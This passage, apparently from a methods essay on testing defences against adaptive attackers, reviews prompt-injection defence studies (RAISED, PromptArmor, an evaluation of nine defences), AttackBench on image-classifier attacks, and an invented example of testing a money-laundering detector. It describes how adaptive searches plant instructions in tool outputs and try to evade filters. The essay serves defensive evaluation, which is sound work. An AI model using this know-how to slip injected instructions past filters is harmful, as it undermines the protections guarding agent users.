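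A cruder control is to run the same attacker on defences known to be weak. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with one adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets, while a filter on the model's output leaked none in 15,000 attacks. The leaks show that the attacker could break some defences, which makes the filter's result more convincing. But an attacker that can persuade a model may not be able to get a secret past a filter, so a filter with a deliberate hole would have been a closer control.

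### The same attack in different software

Even a well-known attack can be weak in a particular implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. Each implementation could use at most 2,000 queries, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

For each attack, they plotted the classifier's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. They also drew a curve for an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest successful change that any implementation found for each image. The attack's score, called optimality, is:

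optimality = (R − area under the attack's curve) / (R − area under the best curve)

R is the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the smallest change at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. If accuracy starts at 90% and the best attack brings it to zero at a change of size 10, R is 9. If the area under the best curve is 3 and the area under the attack's curve is 6, optimality is (9 − 6) / (9 − 3), or 50%.

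The APGD attack had an optimality of 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in a popular software library, for one way of measuring changes to CIFAR-10 images. By default, the library restarted the search five times instead of once, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller changes. But on ImageNet, for another way of measuring changes, the original code reached only 39.1%, while a different library's version reached 97% with a different default error function.

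Removing the limit on changes would hardly have exposed the bad library version, which succeeded on 98.8% of images without a limit. It could find changes that worked, but not small ones. Another attack had a success rate of only 38% to 43% without a limit, which is an obvious failure.

AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on images, so its rankings provide no information about laundering. But people testing laundering detectors can still adopt its practices of counting every query, running a second implementation of each attack, and keeping the best attack found for each case.

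### Two defences whose attackers found little

*RAISED* trains an agent's language model to behave the same whether or not a tool's output contains a planted instruction. On AgentDojo, this training cut the success rate of fixed attacks on the model Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%. *RAISED* also reports tests with PISmith, an adaptive method that rewards an attacking model when its attack succeeds. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero throughout.

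If every attempt earns the same reward, the reward cannot guide the search toward better attempts. The researchers therefore left these runs out of their robustness results, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

The search might have worked if the attacker had been rewarded for getting the model to begin its action, even when the model didn't complete it. In a separate check on 72 cases, the defended Gemma model still began the action 12.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the undefended one, so the attacker could have had some partial successes to learn from. Another option is to train the attacker against a half-trained defence and then move it to the finished one. The paper treated changes to PISmith's procedure as out of scope.

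In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more confident conclusion from one adaptive method. PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model to find and delete planted instructions before the agent reads them. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, none of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The researchers then ran AgentVigil, a program that repeatedly varies attack templates and keeps those that work, once against the undefended agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor. They tested the five best templates from each run on both agents.

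| Templates optimised against | Success, undefended agent | Success with PromptArmor | Planted texts the filter missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 70.48% | 0.00% | 4.86% |
| Agent with PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% | 2.26% |

The last column is odd because the templates optimised against the filter got past it less often than templates optimised without it, and were only about half as effective on an undefended agent. Shi and colleagues take the 0.34% as a sign of robustness to this type of attack, and a filter that is very hard to evade could produce this pattern. But so could a search with so few successes that it chose its five templates almost at random.

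To help separate these explanations, the tester could plant a weakness in the filter, such as ignoring any text laid out as a table, and see whether AgentVigil finds it. Scoring evasion and persuasion separately would give the search more feedback, and it could start from texts the filter had already missed. Results at several budgets would show whether 0.34% was a plateau or just where the search stopped. The tester could also try a second attack method. If the improved search and the second method both failed, the case for PromptArmor would be much stronger.

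### A worked report

All the numbers in this example are invented. A vendor tells a bank that its money-laundering detector has a recall of 95%. The tester sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest accounts and counts a scheme as caught if the detector flags the account that started it. The attacker must deliver at least 95% of the money within 30 days and may add two accounts. The attacker can also query a practice copy of the detector and see the score after every query.

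The vendor's benchmark has 20 templates with 50 schemes each. In step 2, the tester finds that the way the generator inserts schemes gives the launderers unusually many payment partners, and regenerates the schemes without this artifact. Two investigators who have never seen the detector then write 20 new templates with 50 schemes each. The adaptive attack starts from these 1,000 schemes.

| Test | Recall (95% interval) | Fall from the row above (95% interval) |
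|---|---|---|
| Vendor's benchmark | 95% (93–97%) | |
| Artefact removed | 90% (86–94%) | Artefact gap: 5 points (2–8) |
| New templates | 74% (60–88%) | Coverage gap: 16 points (2–30) |
| New templates, after 640 queries per scheme | 38% (23–53%) | Adaptation gap: 36 points (27–45) |

Each interval for recall comes from the 20 template averages:

mean recall ± 2.09 × (standard deviation between templates) / √20

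The factor 2.09 is standard for a 95% interval from 20 values. On the new templates the standard deviation is 30 points, so the margin is 14 points. Treating the 1,000 schemes as independent would have given a margin of less than 3 points.

The coverage gap has a wide interval because it compares two different sets of templates, and the gap could be as small as 2 points. The adaptation gap compares the same schemes before and after the attack, so the tester can estimate it more precisely.

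| Queries per scheme | Recall after random edits | Recall after guided edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 10 | 70% | 62% |
| 40 | 67% | 50% |
| 160 | 64% | 41% |
| 640 | 63% | 38% |

Random edits account for 11 of the 36 points lost at the largest budget. The curve for the guided search has almost levelled off, so the search may be close to the worst case, or it may be stuck. On a copy of the detector with a planted weakness, the guided search finds the weakness for 97% of schemes, compared with 11% for random edits. The search is therefore unlikely to be badly broken, but a better one might still exist.

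The vendor then retrains the detector on the successful attacks, and the retrained detector catches 92% of them. The tester runs a new search using 20 templates that had been kept private. The retrained detector's recall falls to 51%, compared with 40% for the old detector on the same templates. Retraining apparently helped, but by much less than you would infer from the 92%.

For the original detector, the tester may write:

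> With 1% of honest accounts flagged, the detector caught 74% of schemes from 20 new templates (95% interval 60–88%). That share fell to 38% (23–53%) when an attacker who could see the detector's scores had 640 queries per scheme, two extra accounts and 30 days. A stronger attack could lower it further.

The tester cannot claim that the detector catches 74%, or even 38%, of real money laundering. The templates are not a random sample of real laundering, so the intervals apply only to other templates that the same investigators might have written.
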